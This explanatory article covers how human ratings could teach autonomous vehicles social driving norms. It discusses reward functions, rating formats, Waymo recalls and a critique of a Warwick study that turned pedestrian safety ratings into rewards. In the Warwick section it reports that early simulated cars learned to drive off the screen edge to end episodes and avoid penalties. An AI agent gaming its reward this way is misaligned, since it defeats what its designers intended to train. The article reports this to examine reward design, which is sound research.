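# Teaching autonomous vehicles social norms through human ratings of their driving

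## Driving norms, and why ratings might teach them

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a car that does all the driving itself, at least in some areas or conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Drivers, pedestrians and cyclists expect AVs to behave in certain ways, some of which no law spells out. One way to teach an AV these expectations is to show people what the car did, ask them to judge it, and use their judgements to train the car or to choose between versions of its behaviour. A rater is anyone who judges a car's driving in this way, whether a pedestrian, a passenger, a driver, an online worker or a trained expert.

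An AV will often approach a crossing without signals where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The car can stop, slow down or drive on.

Traffic law gives only part of the answer. Britain's Highway Code legally requires drivers to give way to a pedestrian who has stepped onto a zebra crossing, but only advises them to give way to one who is still waiting. In Germany, drivers must let anyone cross at these crossings who visibly wants to. They still have to judge who wants to cross (a person standing there may just be looking at a phone), how early to brake and how much room to leave.

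### Kinds of norm

A legal norm is what traffic law requires. A social norm is a shared expectation about how road users should behave, and it may differ from the law. The research survey *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argues that both kinds of norm govern human driving and that the law alone is a poor guide to it. The law often leaves open how drivers should act. For example, it forbids a driver changing lanes in dense traffic from hitting anyone, but doesn't specify how to get other drivers to make a gap. Drivers also break the law in ways that keep traffic moving. In one of the survey's examples, a driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left crosses a solid white line to pass it on the right.

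Psychologists further divide social norms into descriptive norms, which are what most drivers do, and injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of, however common it is.

The law and the descriptive norm differ on any motorway where most of the traffic runs a little above the limit. To show how the law and the injunctive norm can differ, Wang and colleagues give the example of an AV that stops for a full three seconds at every stop sign. Many traffic codes require a complete stop but set no minimum time, so three seconds is closer to a driving-school rule than to a statute. The wait is still legal, and it confuses the drivers behind, who cannot tell why the car does not move. The descriptive and injunctive norms can differ when a pedestrian is waiting to cross a busy road. Most drivers may go past, though many of them would agree that a driver ought to stop.

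Researchers who want AVs to fit in with other traffic have tended to ask for all of this at once. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as predictable behaviour that meets the expectations of surrounding road users, and includes local driving cultures along with formal and informal rules. The definition does not specify whether a formal or an informal rule takes priority when the two conflict. Wang and colleagues add that they do not want AVs to break traffic regulations to seem human.

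### How a car learns what to aim for

What follows uses a few terms from machine learning. A trajectory is the path of a car over time, including its speed. A car that stops at a crossing and one that rolls through it can follow the same line on a map but have different trajectories. A policy is the rule or trained network that picks the car's next action from its situation. A reward function is the formula that scores behaviour during training, and the policy is trained to earn a high score.

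Reinforcement learning connects these. The policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, the reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. The aim is a high total over the whole drive. If r₀ is the reward at the first moment, r₁ at the next, and so on, the algorithm tries to make the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

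as large as it can, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones. The total matters because braking costs something now and pays off a few seconds later.

Suppose that the reward at the crossing has two parts, the time the car loses and the unease the pedestrian feels:

reward = −(seconds lost) − w × (unease)

The weight w sets how many seconds of delay one point of unease is worth. With hypothetical numbers, the three options score as follows.

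| Action | Seconds lost | Unease | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Slow down | 3 | 2 | −4 | −5 | −7 |
| Drive on | 0 | 6 | −3 | −6 | −12 |

At w = 0.5 the best action is to drive on, at w = 1 to slow down, and at w = 2 to stop, even though the learning algorithm is the same in all three cases. A clock can measure the seconds, but no instrument on the car measures w, and the unease is almost as hard to measure, so engineers need another source for both.

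### Written rules and observed driving

Engineers can write rules that translate traffic law and company policy into instructions anyone can inspect and check. This works for much of driving, but two sensible rules can conflict. In July 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they failed to recognise the zone, or both. Avoiding hazards and staying out of construction zones are both good rules, but in the first of these faults the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

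An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), may show something similar. It describes a defect in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or drawn in its stop arm. The same passage mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so the cars may have broken the law partly because they were designed to be considerate.

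Engineers can also let the car learn from how people drive. In the simplest method, imitation, they record human drivers and train a policy to do what those drivers did in the same situations. They don't have to write down a reward, but the policy learns the descriptive norm, including drivers' bad habits.

A more indirect method infers how much each driver cares about others. Psychologists measure this with social value orientation, an angle φ that sets the balance between a person's own payoff and somebody else's:

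utility = cos φ × (own payoff) + sin φ × (other's payoff)

At 0° the person counts only their own payoff, at 90° only the other's, and at 45° both equally. If stopping delays a driver by six seconds and saves the pedestrian ten, the driver prefers to stop when tan φ is greater than 0.6, or φ is above about 31°. An observer who sees many such choices can estimate the angle. An AV can use the angle to predict what a driver will do next or to set how much weight it gives to others' payoffs.

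Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, applied this measure to a computer game. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds in which one player controlled a car, the other controlled a pedestrian, and both wanted to cross the same spot first. The players could only speed up or slow down. Each started with 50 points, lost points for time spent changing speed, and won 50 for crossing first. A collision wiped out both scores and then took another 100 points from the car's player and another 150 from the pedestrian's. In the best rounds, one player kept a constant speed and yielded while the other accelerated through, and their angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum fell below 90° when both pushed ahead and rose above it when both held back.

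Yang and colleagues drew three principles from the difference between good and bad rounds: the outcome should become predictable early, the two players' concern for each other should be complementary, and the player with the advantage in position or speed should go first. They wrote these principles into the instructions of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and then distilled the result into small policies fast enough to play in real time. When paired with humans, these policies scored nearly four times as high as the baseline strategy and 43% higher than pairs of humans.

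That is a strong result for learning from observation, within a game where players lose points for a collision. But one finding should worry anyone who wants to use the method at a real crossing. From identical starting conditions, the car was more likely to go first. The pedestrian had more to lose, and Yang and colleagues count respect for such advantages as part of good coordination. A car trained on these rounds would learn that pedestrians wait, whereas traffic law often requires the opposite at a crossing and gives priority to the person a collision would hurt most.

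A third approach requires less understanding from the car. In 2018 Nicholas Landolfi and Anca Dragan proposed "socially cohesive" cars, which use the behavior of the vehicles around them as a guide. If every driver nearby pulls over, the AV should probably pull over too, even if it has not worked out that an ambulance is coming. This can help when the car's own rules don't cover a situation, but only if other drivers are in sight and are doing the right thing.

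### What judgements add

Raters can disapprove of what most drivers do. If cars on a road routinely drive past people waiting at the kerb, a policy trained only on footage of that road won't learn that it ought to stop, however much footage it sees. But if a hundred people watch the same footage and seventy disapprove, their ratings reveal the injunctive norm, and engineers can raise w to match. Pedestrians can be raters too. Recorded driving shows what the driver chose but rarely how it felt to stand in front of the car, which is why one group of researchers built a reward function directly from pedestrians' ratings of how safe they felt at a simulated crossing.

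People can also judge events too rare to observe. An AV company may log millions of miles without recording a child who runs onto a crossing while a police officer waves traffic through, but it can simulate the scene in an afternoon and ask people which of several responses they think best. The extreme case is the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked the public whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

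However, raters have nothing at stake in the drive they are judging unless they are in the vehicle or in its path. They may approve of a manoeuvre because it looks smooth. And if driving cultures are as local as Dong and colleagues suppose, ratings from one city may be wrong for another.

### The robotaxi record of autumn 2026

Waymo's problems in autumn 2026 arose largely where temporary arrangements override the normal rules of the road. On 11 November California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" in a statement printed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and also considered a robotaxi that appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two recalls with NHTSA. Each appears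 to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November, without any collision or injury. The second concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the software update for the second problem on 6 November and was still working on a remedy for the first. The company maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers.

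In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold the traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls first meeting one after moving to California and staying behind the police car without knowing what was happening. Hogan argues that driving is as much a social behaviour as a matter of rules. A socially cohesive car would probably have stayed back too, as long as the cars beside it did. Raters could also have helped, since few people would approve of overtaking the police car, and a company can ask them about it before any of its cars meets the situation. Ratings can correct a car's priorities, but they would do less for a car that fails to recognise a closed lane in the first place.

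### From a question to a trained car

At the crossing, the process that turns judgements into driving runs like this:

1. Researchers choose a drive, a rater and a question. "Should the car have stopped?" and "Did you feel safe?" can bring different answers about the same trajectory.
2. The rater answers, either with an absolute rating, which is a score for one drive on a fixed scale, or with a pairwise comparison, which is a choice of the better of two drives through the same situation.
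3. Researchers combine the answers of many raters into one verdict or score. This step is aggregation, and it has to deal with the people who wanted the car to stop and the people who thought slowing down was enough.
4. Engineers turn the result into a reward function, for instance by setting w, or into a rulebook, a set of driving rules with an order of priority among them.
5. A learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward, or the car uses the rulebook to choose among possible trajectories.
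6. Raters judge the new behaviour. The trained car may approach the crossing in a way that nobody rated in the first round, and the new answers go back into the third step.

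## How people are asked to rate a car's driving

Before collecting ratings, researchers decide who the raters are, what form their answers take, how they experience the drive, and what they are asked. Each of these decisions can change whether stopping, slowing down or driving on at the crossing is rated best.

### The rater's position

When the car stops, the pedestrian can cross. The passenger loses a few seconds and feels the braking, and the driver behind also has to brake, perhaps without seeing why. An onlooker is not affected in any of these ways. A trained expert, such as those who score trajectories for Waymo, may notice things the others miss, like how late the car began to slow.

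Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, put the same people in two of these positions. At a real crosswalk on a Spanish university campus, 32 participants took turns as pedestrian and passenger while a self-driving car approached at 30 km/h and stopped. The car began to brake 40 metres from the stopping point in some runs and 20 metres from it in others, which doubled the deceleration from about 0.9 to 1.7 m/s². After each run, the participants rated the braking on a seven-point scale from "too conservative" through "adequate" to "too aggressive". Their ratings for the runs without extra lights or screens were as follows.

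| Braking | Judged as | Conservative | Adequate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and gentle | Pedestrian | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Early and gentle | Passenger | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Late and hard | Pedestrian | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Late and hard | Passenger | 1 | 7 | 24 |

If engineers picked the braking that most people called adequate, pedestrians would give them the late stop and passengers the early one.

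People in different positions also expect different things of each other. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, asked 116 online workers in the United States and Canada to imagine a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. Each person was randomly assigned the role of pedestrian or passenger. When the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, most people in the pedestrian's role said they would move aside, for reasons that included unease at being followed and fear of being hit. Most in the passenger's role wanted the cart to stay behind, many because they thought it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. A cart trained only on what pedestrians said they would do could learn that driving up behind people gets them to move.

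*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car that drives the way they do. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course in a driving simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers on parts of the course in four styles: their own, another student's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they wouldn't recognise it.

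Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, although the difference was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. On each task, at least 80% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was.

Results from fifteen students in a stationary simulator are weak evidence. But *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) cites earlier research with a similar result, in which most respondents wanted an AV to drive more conservatively than they drove themselves. Someone who would roll past the pedestrian when driving may therefore want the car to stop when they are its passenger.

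### The form of the answer

Suppose three people judge two of the car's options on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Stop | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6 | 5 |
| Rater B | 6 | 5 |
| Rater C | 1 | 7 |
| Mean | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Suppose three people judge whether a car should stop or slow down. A and B prefer stopping, A only slightly, while C strongly prefers slowing down. With absolute ratings, slowing down wins because C dislikes the stop so much. If the same people compare the two options pairwise, stopping wins by two votes to one, because C's strong preference counts no more than A's slight one.

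Researchers have other forms to choose from, and each keeps some information and loses some.

| Form | An answer at the crossing | What it yields | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | "Slowing down: 5 out of 7" | How good each drive was, and how large the gaps are | A common scale, since one person's 5 may be another's 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | "Stopping was better than slowing down" | An order that doesn't depend on how people use a scale | How much better it was, and whether either drive was any good |
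| Ranking | "Stop, slow down, drive on" | Several comparisons in one answer | The size of the gaps, and accuracy when the list is long |
| Points deducted for faults | "Minus 2 for braking late" | What the car did wrong | Anything missing from the list of faults |
| Free comment | "I couldn't tell if it had seen me" | The rater's reason | Easy comparison between raters |

Companies have tried to standardize what absolute ratings mean. In *Clearer ratings for you* (Phillips, 2017), Uber announced that riders rating its human drivers would see a definition for each number of stars. Anything below five would mean the rider thought there was at least one issue, and Uber began to require an explanation for these ratings. The changes make a low rating clearer, but riders can no longer use the scale to distinguish an acceptable trip from an excellent one.

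If a car's score is a simple total of points deducted for faults, many small faults can outweigh a serious one. A car that nearly hit a pedestrian could score higher than one that was slightly jerky all day. The British driving test prevents this by failing a candidate for a single serious fault, as well as for more than 15 minor ones.

Free comments can change how engineers interpret a low score. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) quotes a participant in virtual reality (VR) who said that some cars "didn't recognise me and just drove right by". Another participant saw a car stop for someone else and suspected a malfunction. If engineers saw only low scores for driving on, they might conclude that the car was too impatient. The comments suggest that some pedestrians thought the car had failed to detect them, and that a signal showing it had detected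 them might have reassured them.

### The medium

A written description might read: "A car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. It slows down but does not stop." Readers have to imagine the speed, the distance and when the car starts to slow, and they may imagine them differently. Drawings can leave the same gaps. Golchoubian and colleagues used overhead drawings and acknowledged that these gave little idea of the cart's speed, its size or the timing of the encounter. They also doubted whether everyone had imagined being the person in the drawing.

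Video shows the timing of a car's movements but puts the viewer in no danger. A simulator or VR headset places the rater in the scene and lets researchers test driving that would be too dangerous on a street. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) notes that real-road studies have kept cars slow for safety. Its own participants walked on a treadmill to make a total of 540 crossings of a virtual street, where automated cars approached at 35 mph and reacted defensively, normally or aggressively. Participants received a bonus based on how quickly and safely they crossed, so they had something to lose, though much less than on a real road.

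On a real road, researchers can compare what people say with what they do. Izquierdo and colleagues fitted their car with a light strip that turned from red to green when the car began to slow. When the car braked late, 17 of the 32 pedestrians reported "a lot of" or "total" confidence that it would stop for them with the strip on, compared with 10 with it off. Yet they did not step into the lane any earlier with the strip on. From the questionnaire alone, researchers could have concluded that a green light makes up for late braking.

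*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two experiments that may show a similar gap. In a 2021 VR experiment with 20 people in Leeds, trust in AVs was not significantly linked to the decision to cross. In a 2024 online survey in China, 589 people watched videos, and those who trusted AVs more said they were more willing to cross. The results may differ because saying you would cross is easier than stepping out, even in VR. But the samples came from different countries, and 20 people may be too few to detect a modest effect.

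### The question

A car could pass a pedestrian at a safe distance and still be rude. It could also brake hard, which would be considerate to the pedestrian but uncomfortable for the passenger. Raters may therefore prefer different trajectories depending on whether they are asked if the driving was safe, comfortable or morally acceptable. Asking if it was "reasonable" leaves them to weigh all of these together, and the Reasonable Crowd project used that word when it asked people to choose between drives.

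The wording of a question can change which drive people rate higher, as it did at the Spanish crosswalk. When Izquierdo and colleagues asked 32 pedestrians how confident they had been that the car would stop, 15 chose one of the top two answers for early braking and 10 did for late braking. But when the same pedestrians judged whether the braking in the two drives was adequate, late braking did better, as the first table shows.

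A question can also leave out something that should affect how the car drives. In one scene of the golf-cart survey, the cart and a pedestrian approached each other at right angles, much as at the crossing. People rated stopping and slowing down as safer than swerving without changing speed. Golchoubian and colleagues asked only about safety there, so nobody had to consider the passenger's lost time. A seven-point scale of how safe pedestrians feel when they cross also leaves out that time, so engineers who use one have to get the value of time elsewhere.

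### Paying people to predict other people's answers

Raters answer all these questions with their own opinion. Because a social norm is shared, researchers can instead ask raters what they think other people consider appropriate. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), the economists Krupka and Weber found a way to pay people for answering this question carefully.

In Krupka and Weber's method, raters read about a situation and judge each possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then pick one action at random and pay everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session. Krupka and Weber paid $5 or $10 for a match.

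Suppose a car drives past the waiting pedestrian and a match pays $5. One rater thinks this is somewhat appropriate but expects others to disapprove.

| Answer | Rater's estimate that it will be the most common | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | 25% | $1.25 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 60% | $3.00 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 10% | $0.50 |
| Very appropriate | 5% | $0.25 |

The rater earns $2.50 less on average by giving a personal opinion, and so has a reason to report the norm.

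Krupka and Weber convert the four answers into scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and take the mean, which they call N. If 100 raters gave 40, 45, 10 and 5 of these answers in that order, driving on would have an N of about −0.47. They then suppose that people choose actions according to

utility = V(money) + γN

where V is the value a person puts on the money and γ is how much that person cares about the norm. (This is not the γ that discounts later rewards.) For a car, engineers could replace the money with time:

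reward = −(seconds lost) + γN

If stopping takes six seconds and has an N of 0.9, it is better than driving on when 1.37γ is greater than 6, which means γ is above about 4.4. The ratings can be used to find N but not γ. Krupka and Weber estimated γ from how people behaved when real money was at stake, and found that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

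Ratings can differ between actions that have the same outcome. Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate choices in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In another, both start with $5 and the decider can also take. A split of $8 for the decider and $2 for the stranger had an N of −0.44 when the decider gave $2, and −0.67 when the decider took $3. At the crossing, a pedestrian may wait equally long whether the car passes at a steady speed or accelerates to get there first, but raters may well judge the two differently.

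Asking about the shared norm may also reduce how much raters' answers depend on their position. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) used the method with deciders, recipients and uninvolved people in the dictator game, and all three groups reported much the same norms. Passengers and pedestrians might likewise agree on what people expect of a car even if they disagree about its braking. The dictator game involves no physical danger, though, so researchers would need to test this on the road.

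Raters can also match each other without thinking about the norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral answer because people might have chosen it just because it was an obvious answer to match on. Traffic law could have the same effect at a crossing if raters who are unsure what others think all answer according to the legal rule. The payments also reward people for hiding unusual needs. A blind pedestrian who needs the car to stop completely would earn more by answering as most sighted people do.

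### Teaching norms by correction

Engineers can tell from a score that the car did badly, but often not why. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose that people instead correct the norms a robot works from. Their main example is a robot that assists nurses, but the method could apply to a car.

The description of each norm has five parts: the community, the context, the action, how strongly people demand the action of each other, and how many of them do it. The strength of the demand runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest requirement. Under this definition, an instruction is a norm only if enough people both demand it and follow it. This combines the injunctive norm (what people demand) with the descriptive norm (what people do), which causes a problem at pedestrian crossings. If most drivers go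 past waiting pedestrians, there may be no norm of stopping on that road, however many people disapprove.

The method works in four steps:

1. Researchers show members of the community pictures of a context and ask what people are supposed to do there and what they are not allowed to do. The answers become the robot's starting norms.
2. Engineers program the robot to choose the plan that violates these norms least, with more weight on the stronger ones. Efficiency becomes one more norm. If "let waiting pedestrians cross" had a strength of 0.7 and "keep traffic moving" 0.3, stopping would cost 0.3 and driving on 0.7, so the car would stop.
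3. People play a "Norm-Learning Game" with the robot. They give it a context and a task, it proposes a series of actions, and they correct its norms.
4. Researchers repeat the game in VR, where the robot can make mistakes safely, before they try a physical robot.

The players can correct three kinds of mistake. The car may have misread the context, for example by mistaking a person who wants to cross for someone looking at a phone. It may lack a norm, such as waiting longer for someone with a walking stick. Or it may have the right norms but give them the wrong weights, for example by putting the flow of traffic above the pedestrian. Raters who gave one star to Waymo's drives into construction zones could not have told whether the car had failed to recognize the zone or had weighted its norms wrongly, but players who saw the car's proposed plan and norms might have.

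In early tests of the first step, the answer format strongly affected how much people agreed. When 80 people typed whatever norms came to mind, the most common requirement for a scene appeared in 77% of answers on average, and agreement fell quickly for less common requirements. Another 100 people answered Yes or No to requirements that others had listed, and more than nine in ten accepted those listed for the scene. But they also accepted about half of the requirements listed for different scenes, so people may have said Yes partly because the question suggested the requirement. Malle and colleagues had not yet run a full test of the method when they published it.

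### What companies do with feedback

AV companies collect far more ratings than any researcher. After each trip, Waymo asks riders for a rating and comments, including on driving behaviour and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo (2021) wrote that its team reviews all this feedback and uses it to improve the service. In ABC15's *Rider feedback helps shape Waymo's driverless ride-hailing service*, Waymo researcher Naomi Guthrie described working with teams "from engineering to design" to act on what riders report. It is unclear from these accounts whether star ratings ever enter a reward function or only help staff decide which problem to fix next.

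A star rating would be a poor training signal by itself. In 2019 the news site The Information obtained riders' feedback on more than 10,500 Waymo trips. According to Digital Trends' *Waymo's test riders offer honest opinions on its robo-taxi service*, 70% of rides in the Phoenix area had received five stars, so the ratings do little to distinguish one good drive from another. Complaints covered routes and drop-offs as well as shaky driving, and one rider called a trip "downright alarming" without explaining what had happened. Each rating also covers a whole trip. If the car passed one pedestrian in a twenty-minute trip, the algorithm would have to work out which of thousands of actions had lowered the rating.

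A driver who takes over from a car gives more precise feedback, because the moment of the takeover shows roughly where the problem was. In 2023 Tesla began letting drivers send it a voice message after they took over from its Full Self-Driving software, which a driver must supervise. Tesla said the messages would help improve the system but did not say whether it would train the software on them. Even a clear message may show only that the car should not have driven on, not whether it should have stopped or slowed down.

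People outside the car have fewer ways to respond. Anyone who has seen Waymo's cars on the road can comment on their driving through the company's *Get in Touch* page. But pedestrians would have to look for that page, while passengers are asked for a rating after every trip, so Waymo probably hears much more from passengers.

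## Turning pedestrians' safety ratings into a reward function

In 2024, researchers at the University of Warwick used pedestrians' safety ratings directly in a car's reward function. Students walked across a simulated road, rated how safely the car had behaved, and then encountered a car trained on a reward that depended on their ratings. This is the most direct test so far of whether ratings can teach a car how to behave around people who want to cross.

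### The simulated crossing

The researchers built a simple two-dimensional game on a 640 by 480 pixel screen. At each time step, the car could stay still or move in one of eight directions at 1, 2 or 3 pixels per step, giving it 25 possible actions. The pedestrian could move at most 2 pixels per step, so the car could always avoid a collision.

The car's policy was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. In early tests, the cars learned to drive off the edge of the screen because this ended the drive and stopped the penalties. The researchers then blocked every action that would take the car out of view.

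A designer could give such a car the same small penalty at every step until it arrives. The Warwick team trained one agent roughly this way, and it took much longer to learn the route. For their other agents they used reward shaping, which means adding terms that reward useful behaviour along the way. Their reward at each step was

reward = v/v_max + (1 − d/d_max) + (1 − h/2π) − 3

where v is the car's speed, d its distance from the destination and h the angle by which it has just changed direction. Each of the three parts lies between 0 and 1, and a fast, straight-moving car close to its destination scores near 1 on all of them. Subtracting 3 keeps the reward at or below zero, so the car has a reason to finish quickly. A collision ended the drive with an infinitely large penalty.

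Suppose the car is halfway to its destination and pointing straight ahead when it meets the pedestrian.

| Action | Speed part | Position part | Steering part | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Slow down to a third of top speed | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.17 |
| Drive on at top speed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The car scores highest by driving on whenever it can get past without touching anyone. Apart from the collision penalty, nothing in the formula depends on the pedestrian, so a car that misses someone by a pixel gets the same score as one that leaves them plenty of room.

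### How a rating chose the next car

After each drive, the students gave three ratings, for the safety of the car's speed, position and steering. The scale ran from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). The researchers turned each rating into a parameter, θ, and used it as an exponent on the matching part of the reward:

reward = (speed part)^θ₁ + (position part)^θ₂ + (steering part)^θ₃ − 3

They divided the scale into five equal intervals, so that ratings of −3 and −2 both give a θ of −2, ratings of 2 and 3 both give 2, and ratings of −1, 0 and 1 stay the same. A student who rated the speed 0, the position −1 and the steering −2 would next meet the agent with parameters 0, −1 and −2.

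Five values for each of three parameters make 125 combinations. Training a network takes too long to do between drives, so the researchers trained an agent for every combination beforehand. Each agent began as a copy of the one trained on the plain reward, and was then trained for a fixed number of further drives on its own version of the reward. The car seemed to the students to adapt as they rated it, but the software was choosing from these trained agents.

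Turning a rating scale into a reward means choosing cut-offs like these, which can discard a lot of the information in the ratings. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) is a field study of a talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall. One version of the robot learned from a seven-point satisfaction rating, with a 6 or 7 counted as a success and anything lower as a failure, so it learned the same thing from a 5 as from a 1.

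The Warwick team used an exponent so that high ratings would reinforce the car's existing behavior, while low ratings would weaken it and let the agent learn a different behavior during the extra training.

### A problem with the exponent

The formula above gives the plain reward when the exponent is 1, although the researchers say a parameter of 0 does this. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so all three parts would equal 1 whatever the car did, and the reward would always be 0. With a negative exponent, the car would get a higher reward for doing worse, since 0.5 to the power −1 is 2.

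The agents learned to head roughly towards their destination, so the software probably used a different formula from the printed one. The researchers describe a straight line for a parameter of 0, a curve that bends upwards for positive parameters and a curve that bends downwards for negative ones. An exponent of 2^θ, which would take the values ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, would produce all three shapes.

The two versions can be compared on the car's smallest possible turn, 45°, for which the steering part is 0.875. If the subtracted 3 is split equally among the three parts, going straight earns 0 for steering in every case.

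| Steering rating | θ | Reward for the turn, exponent θ | Reward for the turn, exponent 2^θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or −2 | −2 | +0.31 | −0.03 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | −0.23 | −0.41 |

Under either version, when a student rates the steering very unsafe, the car's incentive to avoid turning gets weaker. This is the wrong correction if the student gave that rating because the car swerved.

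The same rule could work well for speed. With an exponent of 2^θ, slowing from top speed to two-thirds of it lowers the plain reward by 0.33, but by only 0.10 after a speed rating of −2. The smaller penalty encourages the car to slow down, which is probably what a frightened pedestrian wants. Whether a low rating improves the car's behavior therefore depends on which part of the reward it applies to.

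### What the students did and how they rated the cars

For course credit, 124 Warwick students took part in the study. Each used a keyboard to steer the pedestrian through 50 trials of 10 to 25 seconds, in five blocks of ten, and rated the car after every trial. Each block began with the plain-reward agent, and after that the ratings determined which car appeared, except in the seventh trial. In that trial, students met either a car that one of the researchers had driven or the agent trained on a fixed penalty per step.

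The median speed rating stayed at 0. For position and steering, the median rose from −1.33 at the start of the first block to −0.66 at the end. This improvement was statistically significant, and much of it came right after the first drive. When the researchers averaged all three ratings, the last car of a block scored significantly higher than the first in blocks one and two, but not in the other three.

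The cars with a human driver scored far higher, with a median of 1.67 compared with −0.67 for the trained agents. The human drivers' position and steering both had a median of 2. Students were willing to use the top of the scale when they saw good driving, so harsh rating alone does not explain the agents' negative scores.

### Did the ratings make the cars better?

The rise of two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale was modest, and the typical rating stayed on the unsafe side. The researchers had also stopped training before the cars' behaviour settled. Many cars came close to their destination and then wandered away, and those driving from right to left often covered about three-quarters of the route before their movements became random. The students gave low steering ratings to cars that changed direction often and sharply. Because the students were mostly judging whether a car could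 drive at all, we learn little from this study about whether ratings can teach a car when to give way.

The change in ratings may also have come more from the students than from the cars. The students had never seen the game before the first trial, and an erratic car is less alarming once a person knows how it moves. The researchers suggest that the students may have lowered their expectations.

The students don't seem to have become steadily more generous, since their ratings of the fixed-penalty agent stayed about the same from block to block. But they only saw this agent in the seventh trial of a block, so its ratings can't show whether they became more generous between the first and tenth trials of the first block, when most of the improvement took place. The agent's median rating was −0.33, higher than the −0.67 for the trained agents as a whole, so shaping the reward and selecting by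 ratings had not produced cars that people liked better than one trained with neither.

The improvement in the second block is better evidence for the method, because ratings rose again after the students had learned the game and the software had gone back to the plain-reward agent. But blocks three, four and five started with the same agent and had the same 125 alternatives. If the ratings reliably led students to better cars, they should have done so in those blocks too. One of the researchers' explanations is that the cars had already improved as far as they could, but this does not fit the procedure, which returned to the plain-reward agent every ten trials.

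The selection rule may explain part of the plateau. As the formula stands, only the latest rating determines the next car, so a student who approves of an improvement can undo it. Suppose a student rates the first car's steering −2, receives a car with a steering parameter of −2, and finds it acceptable. The student rates it 0, and the software returns to a parameter of 0, which is the car the student first rated −2.

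A stronger experiment would add a second group whose cars were picked at random or by another student's ratings. If this group's ratings rose just as much, the rise would come from practice. Without such a group, the first-block result fits both explanations.

The statistics also need correcting. The researchers report Z = −4.27 and p = 0.0000194 both for the shaped agents against the fixed-penalty agent and for the human-driven cars against the trained agents. For the second comparison, they also report a one-sided test with Z = 20. One-sided and two-sided tests of the same data should give a Z of the same size, so somebody probably copied −4.27 into the wrong place. This hardly matters for the comparison between human and trained drivers, because the gap is so large. It matters more for the shaped and fixed-penalty agents, because the researchers call their ratings significantly different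 and then conclude that participants saw no discernible difference.

### Which action earned the rating?

Students in the Warwick game gave one steering rating for a whole drive, which could last up to 641 time steps. A student who gives −2 may mean that the car swung towards the pedestrian, that it wobbled the whole way, or that it kept straight on when it should have steered around them. The car should steer less if it wobbled, but more if it failed to steer around the pedestrian. In machine learning, working out which actions were responsible for a result is called credit assignment.

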